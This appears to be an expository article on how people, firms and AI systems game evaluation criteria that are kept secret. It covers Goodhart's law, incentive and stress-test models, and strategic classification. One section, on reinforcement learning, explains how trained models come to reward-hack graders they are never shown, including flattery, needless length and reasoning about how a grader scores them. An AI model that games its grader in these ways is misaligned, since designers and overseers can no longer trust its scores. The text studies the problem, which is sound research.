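# How AI systems and firms game evaluation criteria they are not shown

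## What it means to game criteria that are kept secret

Evaluators often withhold part of their test. Tax authorities do not publish the rules they use to pick returns for audit, and outside evaluators of AI systems use held-out tests, sets of items they keep from the developer and use only for scoring. They do this mainly to prevent gaming, since someone who knows exactly what counts can work on that and neglect the rest.

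People, firms and AI systems can optimise for a criterion without knowing what it is. This happens when behaviour that meets the criterion gets better results than behaviour that does not, and some process repeats what worked. That process may be a manager who draws conclusions from past results, or a training algorithm that adjusts numbers without drawing any conclusions.

### Goal, proxy, gaming and improvement

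A hygiene inspector wants all ten aisles of a shop to be clean but has time to check only three. The goal is what the evaluator wants, here ten clean aisles, and the proxy is what the evaluator measures instead, here the state of the three. *What's measured is what matters*, an article on targets in the English health service, uses the word synecdoche for the assumption behind such measurement, that a part stands for the whole.

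Gaming means raising the measured score in ways that do not serve the goal. Suppose a shop's cleanliness score depends on only three of its ten aisles. A manager who knows which three can scrub those and move the spoiled stock into the other seven, which raises the score without making the shop cleaner. Repairing the drains under the whole shop also raises the score, but that is improvement because the aisles are cleaner.

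*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines this distinction in causal terms. When a person changes something in response to an evaluation, the change is gaming if it affects the evaluator's verdict but not the person's true quality, and improvement if it affects both. In the paper's example, a software company screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, and applicants notice and contribute more. The company gets better engineers if contributing builds skill, but only more contributions if skill leads people to contribute and not the other way round. An observer sees the same act in both cases, so telling them apart takes causal knowledge. The paper proves that designing a rule that rewards improvement is as hard as discovering the causal structure.

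Rewarding a proxy can have good effects even if the proxy itself causes nothing good. Suppose a shop inspector only sniffs the air at the door. Fresh air there doesn't clean the aisles, but if cleaning the shop is the easiest way to freshen the air, the shop gets cleaner. This fails if there is an easier way to get the same score. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) show in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* that no scoring rule can bring about the effort an evaluator wants if the other side could raise the measured features by moving that effort to unwanted actions. Otherwise, a simple weighted sum of the features is enough. For example, a restaurant can buy good reviews or pay people to check in at the door, but better food raises both figures at once, so a review site that weights the two correctly gives the restaurant more reason to improve its food.

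Gaming is harder to distinguish from real improvement in practice. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) is a paper on strategic classification, the study of decision rules for people or firms who change their features to get a better decision. It criticizes earlier models for sorting features in advance into those that can improve true quality and those that cannot, because evaluators often lack the knowledge to do this. In the paper's own model, the region where people game depends on the decision rule in use.

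### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general problem is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began setting monetary targets, and each chose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, especially for the measures the banks had chosen. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person account on a central-banking blog, describes the law as a throwaway line at a conference in Sydney, based on only limited observation. The line was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Goodhart (2006) repeated those words three decades later in an article on inflation in the European monetary union. The better-known version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn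 Strathern.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four ways in which the link between proxy and goal can fail:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so whoever picks the highest scores picks luck along with quality. A chain that gives a prize to the best-scoring of its five hundred shops will usually find that shop less impressive on a second visit.
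- Extremal: the link held over the ordinary range and fails at the extremes to which optimisation pushes. A gauge that measures wind well in ordinary weather may read too low in winds beyond its design limits, so its top readings no longer track storm damage as the lower ones did.
- Causal: the evaluator's own intervention changes the relationship. Wind speed is a good guide to where to build windmills until there are so many windmills that they slow the wind.
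- Adversarial: another party with aims of its own acts on the proxy. Eighteenth-century Britain taxed houses by the number of their windows, as a stand-in for size, and according to Nautilus' *Are Healthcare Metrics Hurting Healthcare* people bricked windows up to pay less.

Secrecy directly affects only the adversarial variant, because the evaluated party responds to the proxy only in that variant. The regressional variant doesn't require anyone to know the proxy. If the chain never tells its shops how it scores them, the prize still goes partly to luck, and Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this is true of any inexact measure.

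Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. If all good features draw on the same limited resources, maximising a proxy drives each feature it omits to its lowest possible value. In Neth's example, two features, x and y, matter equally and are subject to the limit 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best reachable state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximising x alone ends with x near 4.25 and y at zero, for a total of about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who starts with both at 3, a total of 6, but a small gain for someone who starts with both at 2, a total of 4. So proxy optimisation does most harm where the features were already in fair balance. The theorem describes where the process ends but gives no rate, so a proxy could still do good for a while.

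### What an evaluator can hide

An undisclosed criterion is any part of an evaluation that the evaluator withholds, and the deliberate withholding is opacity. The inspector can hide several things:

- the items, here which three aisles the check will cover
- the weights, such as how much a dirty floor counts against a broken refrigerator
- the pass mark
- the timing of the visit
- the fact that a test is going on at all, by coming as a customer

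*Targets, inspections, and transparency*, a British article on health-care regulation, adds the identity of the assessor, which managers could otherwise find out in advance.

Keeping one of these details secret does not stop staff from exploiting the ones they know. If the inspector secretly draws the three aisles by lot but announces the date, staff can clean all ten the evening before and none for the rest of the year, and the inspector learns nothing about an ordinary day. If the date is secret but the weights are public, staff can attend to whatever weighs most in every aisle and ignore the rest.

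A manager who knows the pass mark can work out how much neglect is safe without knowing which aisles the inspector will visit. Suppose the inspector arrives without warning, checks three of the shop's ten aisles, freshly chosen at random, and passes the shop if no more than one is dirty. A manager who permanently neglects two aisles fails only if the inspector checks both, which happens in 8 of the 120 possible draws, or about 7 per cent. If the rule allows no dirty aisles, the same neglect fails in 64 of the 120 draws, or about 53 per cent.

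The hardest thing to keep secret is that a test is happening. Staff who recognize an inspector need to behave well only during the visit.

### Five routes to a hidden criterion

Leakage occurs when the evaluated party gets information about a hidden criterion. Four of the five routes by which optimisation reaches such a criterion are forms of leakage. The fifth, selection on outcomes, can work even if nobody learns anything about the criterion.

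Suppose the inspector secretly checks the same three aisles every time, and a chain closes its worst-scoring shops each year and copies the habits of the best. Managers differ in which aisles they happen to keep clean. After some years, most surviving shops keep those three aisles clean, though no manager can say why they matter more than the others. Manheim and Garrabrant count evolution as this kind of selection pressure, since each generation descends from the survivors of the previous one.

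A single shop can use repeated scores to deliberately find out which aisles are checked. The manager cleans everything except one aisle, chooses a different aisle to leave dirty at each visit, and watches the score. If the checked aisles stay the same and the score is otherwise steady, ten visits are enough to identify all three. This method does not work if new aisles are picked for each visit.

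People can infer hidden criteria from experience, without any score from the current test. A manager who has worked elsewhere may know that inspectors start near the entrance and care about meat, just as a student may learn from past papers what an exam is likely to cover. People can also learn from decisions about others. Kleinberg and Raghavan write that secrecy is "not viewed as a robust solution", because details of an evaluation tend to leak to those who observe its decisions.

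Criteria can also leak in the ordinary sense, when an insider discloses them or a document gets out. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that secrecy creates inequality between insiders who know how the system works and outsiders who do not. A partly leaked criterion may therefore reward connections more than a published one would.

Those being evaluated can make the other routes more effective by pooling what they learn. If fifty shops compare notes, each can study fifty scores instead of one. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) cites a study of Uber drivers who formed coalitions in online communities to game the company's system for managing their work. Uber found some of the loopholes and kept changing the system to make gaming harder. Drivers who share information may therefore be able to game a criterion that none of them could game alone.

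### Why a model need not see its grader

In reinforcement learning, an AI model produces an output, an automated grader scores it, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. In the simplest version, the change is proportional to (R − b) · ∇ log p(y), where y is the output, p(y) is the probability the model gave it, R is its score and b is a baseline, such as the average score of comparable outputs. ∇ log p(y) is the direction of parameter change that makes y more likely. The algorithm moves the parameters in that direction if the output scored above the baseline, and in the opposite direction if it scored below.

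This formula includes the grader's score but not its code, and the score is enough for training to fit a model to criteria it is never shown. A pass-or-fail grader gives at most one bit of information per output, but a training run may score millions of outputs. Suppose a task asks for a program with ten functions and the grader tests three. A program in which only those three work gets the same score as a perfect one. Each update reinforces whatever produced the three working functions and does not directly push the model to fix the other seven. This is selection on outcomes within a single model, and it works whether or not the model represents the grader. Recent models sometimes also reason openly about how a grader will score them.

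Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, generalise this idea. Reward hacking occurs when an AI system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in its grader. In their model, a quality that the grader covers has an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w, where w is the designer's true weight, r is the grader's, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the score drives behaviour, while a quality that the grader does not cover has a weight of only (1 − λ)w. With a fixed budget of effort, the system therefore puts less into uncovered qualities than the designer would choose. Wang and Huang explain flattery and needless length similarly, as qualities that graders weight more heavily than designers do. The system needs no knowledge of the grader, because the argument requires only that it behave as if it maximised the weighted sum. They call the result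 inevitable, but their assumptions guarantee only its direction; its size depends on λ and could be slight.

Experiments by Gao and colleagues show the effect when the grader is a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recounts that once training had moved the model far enough from its starting point, its score from the reward model kept rising while its quality by a separate, more trusted standard fell. Only a separate evaluation outside the training loop revealed the decline, which did not appear in the usual training charts.

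### The dispute over secrecy

Those who favour secrecy expect it to make people spread their effort across the whole goal. *Targets, inspections, and transparency* argues for making assessment more random, even though this makes it less transparent. It traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham and compares it to the unseen examination. A student who cannot predict the questions has a reason to study the entire syllabus. In the shop, drawing the aisles afresh for each inspection gives every aisle a three-in-ten chance of being checked, so neglecting any of them is risky. Economists have derived formal conditions under which hidden weights have a similar effect.

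The opposing view is that secrecy only replaces the stated proxy with a guessed one. A manager who does not know which aisles count may guess that the ones by the entrance do, and clean those. If the guess is right, the gaming continues as before. If it is wrong, the cleaning improves neither the score nor the aisles that most needed work, and an open list of three well-chosen aisles might have worked better.

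Gaming secret criteria depends largely on whether the evaluated party has any basis for guessing them. Fixed criteria provide one, while criteria drawn at random each time from everything the goal covers provide very little. But a draw can only include what the inspector is able to check. If a store's inspectors choose aisles at random but never enter the storeroom, the staff will eventually notice that the storeroom goes unchecked.

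Cofone and Strandburg doubt that secrecy is needed as often as evaluators claim. They argue that disclosure seriously raises the risk of gaming only when four conditions hold together: the proxy is loose enough to leave room for gaming, the disclosure concerns something people can change, changing it is worthwhile, and the change does not make them any more deserving. Many criteria fail at least one of these conditions. Nobody can change their age to suit a lender, for example, so hiding the weight on age prevents no gaming. They add that evaluators have interests of their own, and that a claim about gaming can shield a biased or careless rule from scrutiny.

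## Incentive models: paying or testing by hidden rules

Economists study hidden criteria with principal-agent models, in which one party, here the evaluator, rewards an agent whose effort it cannot see. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the agent several tasks instead of one. Pay then affects both how hard people work and how they divide their attention among their duties. Factory workers paid by the piece may make more pieces of lower quality, or neglect their machines. If schools pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers may stop teaching creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

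When two tasks compete for an agent's hours, an evaluator who wants work on both has to make an extra hour on each equally worthwhile to the agent. This is impossible if the evaluator cannot measure one of the tasks, because any reward for the other pulls effort away from it. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage with no bonus can then be best, even if a good measure of the other task exists. They also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another.

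In their model, the agent values an uncertain wage at its average, minus the cost of effort, minus a risk charge of ½ × r × the variance of the wage, where r measures how much the agent dislikes risk. Hidden weights make the wage less certain, which raises the risk charge, and an agent who is free to leave will want compensation for it.

### A coin toss between two tasks

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent has ten hours to divide between two tasks. An hour on task A yields 1.2 units and an hour on task B yields 1. The evaluator wants some of both. If pay depends on the total, the agent puts all ten hours into A and produces 12 units, since every hour moved to B would lower the total.

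Now suppose the evaluator pays £1 a unit for only one task, and tosses a coin after the work is done to decide which. An agent who spends a hours on A earns on average ½ × 1.2a + ½ × (10 − a) = 5 + 0.1a. This rises with a, so a risk-neutral agent, who cares only about average pay, still puts all ten hours into A even though the weights are hidden.

An agent with logarithmic utility, for whom an extra pound matters less the more they already have, maximises ½ ln(1.2a) + ½ ln(10 − a). The factor 1.2 only adds a constant, which does not affect the choice, so the best split is five hours on each task. Spending all ten hours on A would mean an even chance of earning nothing. An agent who was better at B would choose the same split, so the evaluator does not need to know which task the agent is better at.

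The evaluator has to pay more to get this balance. With five hours on each task, the agent earns either £6 or £5. If the evaluator had openly paid 50p for every unit of either kind, the agent would have put all ten hours into A and earned £6 for certain. To an agent with logarithmic utility, an even chance of £6 or £5 is worth £√30, or about £5.48, so the evaluator must raise pay by about 9.5 per cent to leave the agent as well off as under the open rule. Of the 52p shortfall, 50p comes from moving hours to the less productive task. Only about 2p comes from the remaining risk, because the agent splits the hours to guard against a bad toss and so removes most of the risk.

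### Hidden weights against an agent who knows more

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyse a general version of this problem. Half of all agents find task 1 cheaper and half find task 2 cheaper. Each agent knows which type they are, but the evaluator knows only the odds and the size of the difference, λ: effort on the costlier task costs λ times as much as effort on the cheaper one. The evaluator observes noisy results on both tasks and values balance, with a benefit of

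(δ × smaller effort + larger effort) / (δ + 1),

where δ is at least 1 and a higher δ means that balance matters more. One of their motivating cases is the ranking of American law schools by U.S. News, which published its weights. The schools knew more than the magazine about how to raise their own figures, and some cut their numbers of full-time students to lift the median admission score.

If the evaluator knew the agent's type, an open contract could get balanced effort by paying λ times as much for the task the agent finds harder. Ederer and colleagues prove that when the evaluator doesn't know the type, no menu of open linear contracts, in which pay is a weighted sum of the results, can get both types to work on both tasks. This holds for any difference in difficulty between the tasks, however small. Suppose the evaluator publishes two contracts, one meant for each type. The contract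 for agents who find task 2 harder pays extra for task 2, which makes it even more attractive to agents who find task 2 easier. They take that contract and work only on task 2. Making the other contract more generous only moves the problem to the other type.

In their opaque scheme, the evaluator tells the agent two pay formulas and says that a fair coin will choose between them:

- w = α + βx₁ + kβx₂
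- w = α + βx₂ + kβx₁

Here w is the wage, x₁ and x₂ are the measured results, α is a fixed sum, β is the strength of the incentive, and k, between −1 and 1, is the relative weight of the less favoured task. The agent knows everything about the weights except how the coin will fall. When the scheme gets work on both tasks, the gap between the two efforts is

ln[(λ − k) / (1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)].

When k = 0, the gap reduces to ln λ / (rβ), so it is half as large for an agent twice as averse to risk. A lower k also narrows the gap, because it makes the toss matter more. If k is 1/λ or higher, the two formulas are so similar that the agent does only the easier task.

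The scheme adds risk in two ways. The toss itself is a gamble, and because each formula leans on one task, errors in measuring the two tasks cancel out less than they would under equal weights. A suitable open contract therefore gives the evaluator a better result than the coin toss in any of these cases:

- The evaluator knows which task the agent finds cheaper.
- The agent finds both tasks equally costly, and the measurement errors are not perfectly correlated.
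- The agent is not averse enough to risk for the toss to produce work on both tasks.
- The evaluator's wish for balance is no stronger than the agent's preference between the tasks (δ ≤ λ).

If the evaluator values balance highly enough, opacity outperforms every open menu in three limiting cases. The first is when the agent has only a very weak preference between tasks, the second is when the agent is very risk-averse and the measurement errors are very small, and the third is when the errors are either tiny or almost perfectly correlated. In each case, the evaluator does nearly as well as if it knew the agent's type. Numerical results show that opacity can also outperform open menus outside these cases, as long as λ is not too large and δ is large enough.

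All of this compares the coin toss only with linear contracts. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if contracts could be arbitrarily complex, an open one could give the same incentives as any coin-toss scheme for less in wages. It might, for instance, pay less when the two results are far apart. They reply that such a contract would be hard to describe and understand, whereas a toss between two simple formulas would not. This weakens the case for secrecy here, because an evaluator who can explain a direct penalty for imbalance doesn't need to hide anything.

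### When to announce the check

Secrecy can also work on people who are indifferent to risk, if the evaluator has enough checks that people face a real chance of being checked anywhere. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), Lazear uses the policing of roads to work out when a school should announce its exam questions. He set out the model in a 2004 working paper, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*.

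There are Z miles of road and G police officers, each of whom can watch one mile. A driver gains V from speeding on a mile and pays a fine of K if caught. If the officers' positions are secret, the expected fine per mile is KG/Z. If the positions are public, the fine is certain on G miles and zero on the rest. This gives a condition for each policy:

- If V < KG/Z, secrecy is better, because everyone obeys the limit everywhere.
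- If KG/Z < V < K, announcing is better. Under secrecy everyone would speed everywhere, while an announcement at least protects the G miles with police.
- If V > K, even a certain fine does not stop anyone, so neither policy works.

Suppose ten officers each watch one mile of a 100-mile road and the fine is £100, so the expected fine is £10 a mile when their positions are secret. Drivers who gain £6 a mile from speeding will obey the limit on all 100 miles if the positions are secret, but only on the ten watched miles if they are public. Drivers who gain £20 a mile will not obey anywhere if the positions are secret, but will obey on the ten watched miles if they are public.

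In the exam version, a student faces n items of knowledge and m questions. V is the effort needed to learn an item, and K is the loss from being unable to answer a question. With secret questions, the student learns everything if V < mK/n and nothing otherwise.

The choice is less stark when some items or students are harder to teach than others. Lazear gives an example with 100 items, ten questions and a loss of 0.5 per missed question, where the effort needed to learn an item varies between 0 and 1. If most of these values are near the top of that range, students learn on average 2.5 of the ten announced items, but only 0.25 of the 100 items if the questions are secret. If most are near the bottom, they learn 7.5 items with announced questions and 9.75 with secret ones. With other distributions of effort, it is best to announce part of the syllabus and draw all the questions from it.

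Lazear sees the same logic in ordinary practice. Primary schools tell children which ten words will be in Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may learn only the general area of an exam. On the July 4 weekend of 2004, the California Highway Patrol announced on television that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) show that random bursts of intense surveillance can be part of the best policy for several possible police aims, and they find support for the theory in Belgian traffic data.

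The better policy also depends on the evaluator's purpose. A tax authority with few auditors prevents more cheating if it announces which deductions it will audit, but raises more money if it keeps them secret, because everyone then cheats and those caught pay a fine larger than the tax they owed. Lazear's comparison of exams considers only the incentive to learn. A student who has learned ten announced items can get full marks while knowing nothing else. Announcing the questions may therefore increase learning but make the score useless to a university or employer that uses it to judge what the student knows.

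### Secret tests that frighten banks

A secret test can also deter behavior the evaluator wants. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) study this problem in bank stress tests, where a regulator uses a model to estimate how a bank would fare in a crisis. They ask whether the regulator should show banks the model.

In the 2020 working paper of the same title, Leitner and Williams give the bank a choice between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows how much the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator's model produces only a noisy estimate. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but society benefits only if the asset's crisis value is high enough. A bank with the safe asset always passes. A bank with the risky asset passes if the regulator's estimate reaches the pass mark. Otherwise, it must switch to the safe asset and bear a cost c.

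If the regulator reveals the estimate in advance, the bank buys the risky asset whenever the asset will pass, even if the bank knows it is bad. The bank is then gaming the test by exploiting the model's errors. If the estimate is secret, the bank invests only if pu ≥ (1 − p)c, where p is the probability of passing, u is the gain from the risky asset and c is the cost of failing. At an 80 per cent chance of passing, the gain must be at least a quarter of the cost of failing, and at a 50 per cent chance it must at least equal that cost. Better assets are more likely to pass, so secrecy discourages the worst investments most. But it can also discourage good ones, because a bank with a sound asset cannot be sure of passing.

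Leitner and Williams prove that complete secrecy is better than complete disclosure if the regulator can set the pass mark freely. The regulator lowers the mark until banks no longer fear making useful investments, while the remaining risk of failure still discourages many bad ones. Some bad investment continues even at the best pass mark. The regulator must also sometimes fail a bank whose investment looks worthwhile on the evidence, because the threat would otherwise be weaker.

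The repair can fail if the regulator must use one pass mark for very different banks. A mark low enough to reassure a bank with a high cost of failing does little to restrain a bank with a low one. In a numerical example where this cost varies around a median of 2, secrecy is better when banks have similar costs, but disclosure is better when their costs differ enough.

The regulator can also take a middle course by telling the bank only whether the estimate is above or below a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is higher than the pass mark. A bank that hears "above" knows it will pass and invests however bad the asset is. A bank that hears "below" may still pass, but it now sees failure as more likely and becomes more careful. This policy is useful when banks take too much risk under secrecy alone and a harder test would block too much good investment. According to Leitner and Williams, some disclosure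 may be best if banks are strongly inclined to take risks or if capital shortfalls do little damage.

If the regulator cannot change the pass mark and secrecy makes banks too timid, the cutoff should instead be below the mark. The regulator then warns banks about the clearest failures in advance, so a bank that gets no warning can invest with more confidence.

Cutoff rules are best only among monotone rules, which divide the estimates into consecutive ranges and reveal which range the estimate falls in. For some values in the Leitner and Williams working paper, the regulator does better by sending the encouraging message for the highest estimates and some very low ones. The message then no longer guarantees a pass, so banks that receive it stay more careful.

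A bank might also spend money on predicting the test instead of measuring its own risk. Leitner and Williams suggest that if prediction is cheap enough, keeping the test's model secret could lead the bank to spend only on prediction, and publishing the model would at least avoid that wasted work. They leave this possibility out of their main analysis, although it is what opponents of secrecy fear most.

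### Commitment, attitudes to risk and learning

In Ederer and colleagues' basic scheme, the evaluator commits to choosing the formula by a fair coin toss before the agent starts work, but they find that this commitment is not essential. If the evaluator instead chooses the odds while the agent is working, the only equilibrium is still a fair toss, provided the two types of agent are equally common. If the evaluator picks the formula after seeing the results, the agent balances the tasks even more, because heavy work on one task makes that task less likely to carry the higher weight.

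The announcements in Lazear's model depend more on trust. Once a tax authority has published its audit list and taxpayers cheat on everything else, it has a reason to depart from the list. If taxpayers expect this, the announcement becomes less effective. For bank tests, Leitner and Williams find that secrecy still beats full disclosure when the regulator cannot commit to a rule for passing and failing banks. Partial disclosure does require commitment, because a regulator free to choose would always send the discouraging message. They consider such commitment reasonable for annual tests.

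The evaluator also needs to know how much the agent dislikes risk. In the coin-toss illustration, an agent whose utility is the square root of pay puts about 5.5 hours into task A, close to an even split. An almost risk-neutral agent, whose utility is pay to the power 0.9, puts in about 8.4. An evaluator who mistakes the second agent for the first will get a much less even split than intended. A large company that can spread its losses over many sites may be nearly risk-neutral even if its managers are not. Laboratory tests can check whether people respond to random contracts as the theory predicts.

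The same doubt applies to AI systems. The simplest reinforcement learning algorithm trains a model to raise its average score, so the trained model is comparable to a risk-neutral agent. Choosing between two linear scores by coin toss would then give it no reason to balance two tasks. Random checks like Lazear's don't have this weakness because they rely on the expected penalty, not on risk aversion.

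All three models describe a single round, although real regulators revise their models and real agents remember past results. If the agent in the coin-toss illustration has logarithmic utility and comes to believe that task A will count with probability p, its best choice is to spend 10p hours on A. An agent who has noticed that A counts seven times in ten will therefore spend seven hours on it. Repeated rounds can thus upset the balance of effort between the tasks if the draw follows a pattern.

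Repeating the coin toss weakens the incentive, even if each toss is fair and the agent has no pattern to learn. Suppose the evaluator tosses the coin in each of fifty weeks and the agent cares only about total pay for the year. Good and bad tosses largely cancel out. Working almost entirely on A brings in about £300 on average, which an agent with logarithmic utility values as much as a certain £297 or so. Splitting the hours evenly brings in only about £275, so the agent goes back to spending nearly all its time on A. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to let one toss, or very few, decide the whole year's pay.

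## Classification models: guessing a hidden decision rule

Many evaluators make a yes-or-no decision instead of paying by results, as when a bank grants or refuses a loan or a university admits or rejects an applicant. The study of how people game such decisions is called strategic classification, and its standard form comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). The paper begins with the finding that the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school. If a school selected pupils by this number, parents could fill an attic with unread books.

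### A published rule and the response to it

The evaluator moves first and publishes a rule f, which assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible set of features. An applicant with features x can change them to y at a cost c(x, y). The applicant's best response is the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y). Moving from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so a rejected applicant makes the change with the lowest c that leads to acceptance if that c is less than 2, and otherwise changes nothing. The evaluator wants its decisions to match applicants' true quality, which these changes do not affect.

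The evaluator can plan for this response by setting a higher cutoff. Suppose that applicants who score 60 or more are qualified, and that anyone can raise their score by up to 10 points without becoming better qualified. If the evaluator publishes a cutoff of 70, all the qualified applicants can reach it, and no one else can. The rule sorts everyone correctly, but qualified applicants who start below 70 must spend effort to pass.

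Hardt and colleagues give an algorithm that learns a nearly optimal rule of this kind from examples. It works efficiently for separable costs, where each set of features has a price and an applicant pays the difference between the old set and the new one, as when buying more books. They prove that for general costs, even finding an approximately optimal rule is computationally intractable. They also tested the method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it classified more accurately than a standard method even when spammers gamed it only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong. They hoped that such rules would sometimes let an evaluator publish its criteria and still do as well as it could by keeping them secret, but accepted that secrecy might be necessary in other cases.

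### The price of opacity

An evaluator might use a robust rule and also keep it secret, hoping for double protection. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, analyse this policy. Each applicant sees some examples of other people's features and the decisions on them, forms an estimate g of the rule f, and responds to g as if it were the real rule. The price of opacity is

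err(f, g) − err(f, f),

where err(f, g) is the share of applicants whom f misjudges when they respond to g. If the price is positive, the evaluator would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

In the example, suppose the evaluator keeps the cutoff of 70 but hides it:

- If applicants believe it is 65, those between 55 and 65 raise their scores to 65, and those between 65 and 70 see no need to do anything. All the qualified applicants between 60 and 70 therefore fail.
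- If applicants believe it is 75, those between 65 and 75 raise their scores to 75 and pass. Those between 60 and 65 think the cutoff is out of reach, so they do not try, and they fail.

Even a small underestimate of the cutoff makes many applicants fail. If applicants believe the cutoff is 69 when it is 70, everyone who starts between 60 and 70 still fails, because they raise their scores only to 69 or don't try to raise them at all. If they believe it is 71, only those who start between 60 and 61 fail.

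Secrecy hurts an evaluator who has planned for gaming, but it helps one who has not and sets the cutoff at 60. When this cutoff is public, unqualified applicants with scores from 50 up get in. When it is secret and applicants believe it is 65, those below 55 give up, so only unqualified applicants from 55 up get in. If applicants believe it is 75, nobody below 60 tries to game the rule, and every applicant is classified correctly.

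Ghalme and colleagues give a general condition under which secrecy does harm. Their "enlargement set" is the group of applicants whose result depends on whether the rule is public, and they prove that everyone in it would pass under the public rule but fail under the hidden one. The price of opacity is positive if this set contains more than twice the share of applicants that the public rule misjudges. Secrecy can correct only the public rule's mistakes, so in a set more than twice that size, new mistakes must outnumber corrections.

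Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the cutoff is 66. If the cutoff is public, the evaluator wrongly admits applicants between 56 and 60, who make up 4 per cent of the total. If it is hidden and applicants believe it is 60, everyone between 56 and 66 fails. This enlargement set is 10 per cent of applicants, more than twice the 4 per cent error under the public cutoff. Hiding the cutoff corrects those errors but wrongly rejects the 6 per cent of applicants between 60 and 66, so the error rate rises by 2 percentage points.

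To measure the harm from hiding a decision rule, Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 real loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform. They treated the platform's own risk grades as the truth and simulated how applicants would change six features, such as available credit and the number of credit inquiries. When the rule was public, the robust method nearly matched the roughly 84 per cent accuracy of an ordinary classifier on data without gaming. When the rule was hidden, accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower if applicants had seen few examples, and about 4 points lower if each had seen 4,096. Many applicants changed their features in the right direction but not by enough. When examples were scarce, the hidden rule rejected roughly half of the creditworthy applicants whom the public rule would have accepted.

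These losses depend partly on the simulated applicants treating their estimate of the cutoff as certain. A more cautious applicant with a score of 62 who guesses that the cutoff is 69 might aim for 72 and pass. Ghalme and colleagues leave such strategies to future work. They also found that hiding the rule can reduce the classifier's errors, and in one simulation with two overlapping groups it did so however many examples applicants saw. The loan experiment shows what would happen if people responded as assumed, but unlike a field experiment in Kenya, it did not observe people's actual responses.

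Ghalme and colleagues show that an evaluator who knows what applicants believe about the rule can learn a good rule for that belief from examples, much as they could if the rule were public. But some beliefs limit how good the rule can be. If everyone believes the cutoff is 65, applicants who started anywhere between 55 and 65 all end up with a score of 65, and no cutoff can separate the qualified from the rest. Publishing a cutoff of 70 avoids this because the two groups' scores stay apart when applicants believe the cutoff is 70.

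### Rules that change while applicants remember

Applicants may also guess a hidden rule from earlier versions, as students do when they look up last year's admission cutoff. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies an evaluator who judges applicants one at a time and adjusts the rule after mistakes. Applicants cannot see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones. The most recent of these has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1 and a higher γ gives older rules more weight.

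Suppose an evaluator has long accepted certificate A and secretly switches to certificate B, and qualified applicants can get either. If applicants multiply the weight of past rounds by γ = 0.9 after each new round, they keep presenting A for seven rounds, until B has more than half the total weight. If γ is 0.99, this takes 69 rounds. The evaluator wrongly rejects a qualified applicant in each of these rounds, even though it has already found the right rule, and it could stop these mistakes immediately by announcing the rule.

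Secrecy also makes it harder for the evaluator to learn. In the standard model with a public rule, applicants who cannot pass do not change their features, so when the evaluator wrongly rejects someone, it sees that person's true features and can correct the rule. When the rule is hidden, applicants may change their features and still be rejected. If several kinds of applicant can end up looking the same, the evaluator cannot tell which kind it has misjudged.

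Shao and colleagues find that these effects can multiply the number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9, or by the largest number of different starting features that applicants can disguise as the same one. These are worst-case results for evaluators that do not randomise, and they assume that some available rule would judge everyone correctly after applicants adapted to it. An evaluator that used that rule from the start would make no mistakes, whether or not it published the rule. If there are few candidate rules, an evaluator can also limit its mistakes to roughly the number of rules by accepting anyone whom any remaining rule would accept and dropping rules that prove too lenient.

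In the shop example, checking different aisles at each visit was useful because it kept managers from neglecting any of them. But a qualified applicant has to know which certificate to bring, so secretly changing the rule can lead the evaluator to reject people it wants to accept.

### Publishing the odds but not the draw

An evaluator can also publish a rule that includes a lottery, so that applicants know their chances but not the result. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a simple example. Half the applicants are unqualified and score 1, and the other half are qualified and score 2, the highest possible score. Raising a score from 1 to 2 costs half of what acceptance is worth. If the evaluator accepts only those who score 2, all the unqualified applicants raise their scores to 2, and the evaluator is right about only half of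 the applicants. No other fixed rule does better. But if the evaluator accepts everyone who scores 2 and accepts each applicant who scores 1 with a probability of one half, raising a score gains no more than it costs, so nobody cheats and the evaluator is right 75 per cent of the time.

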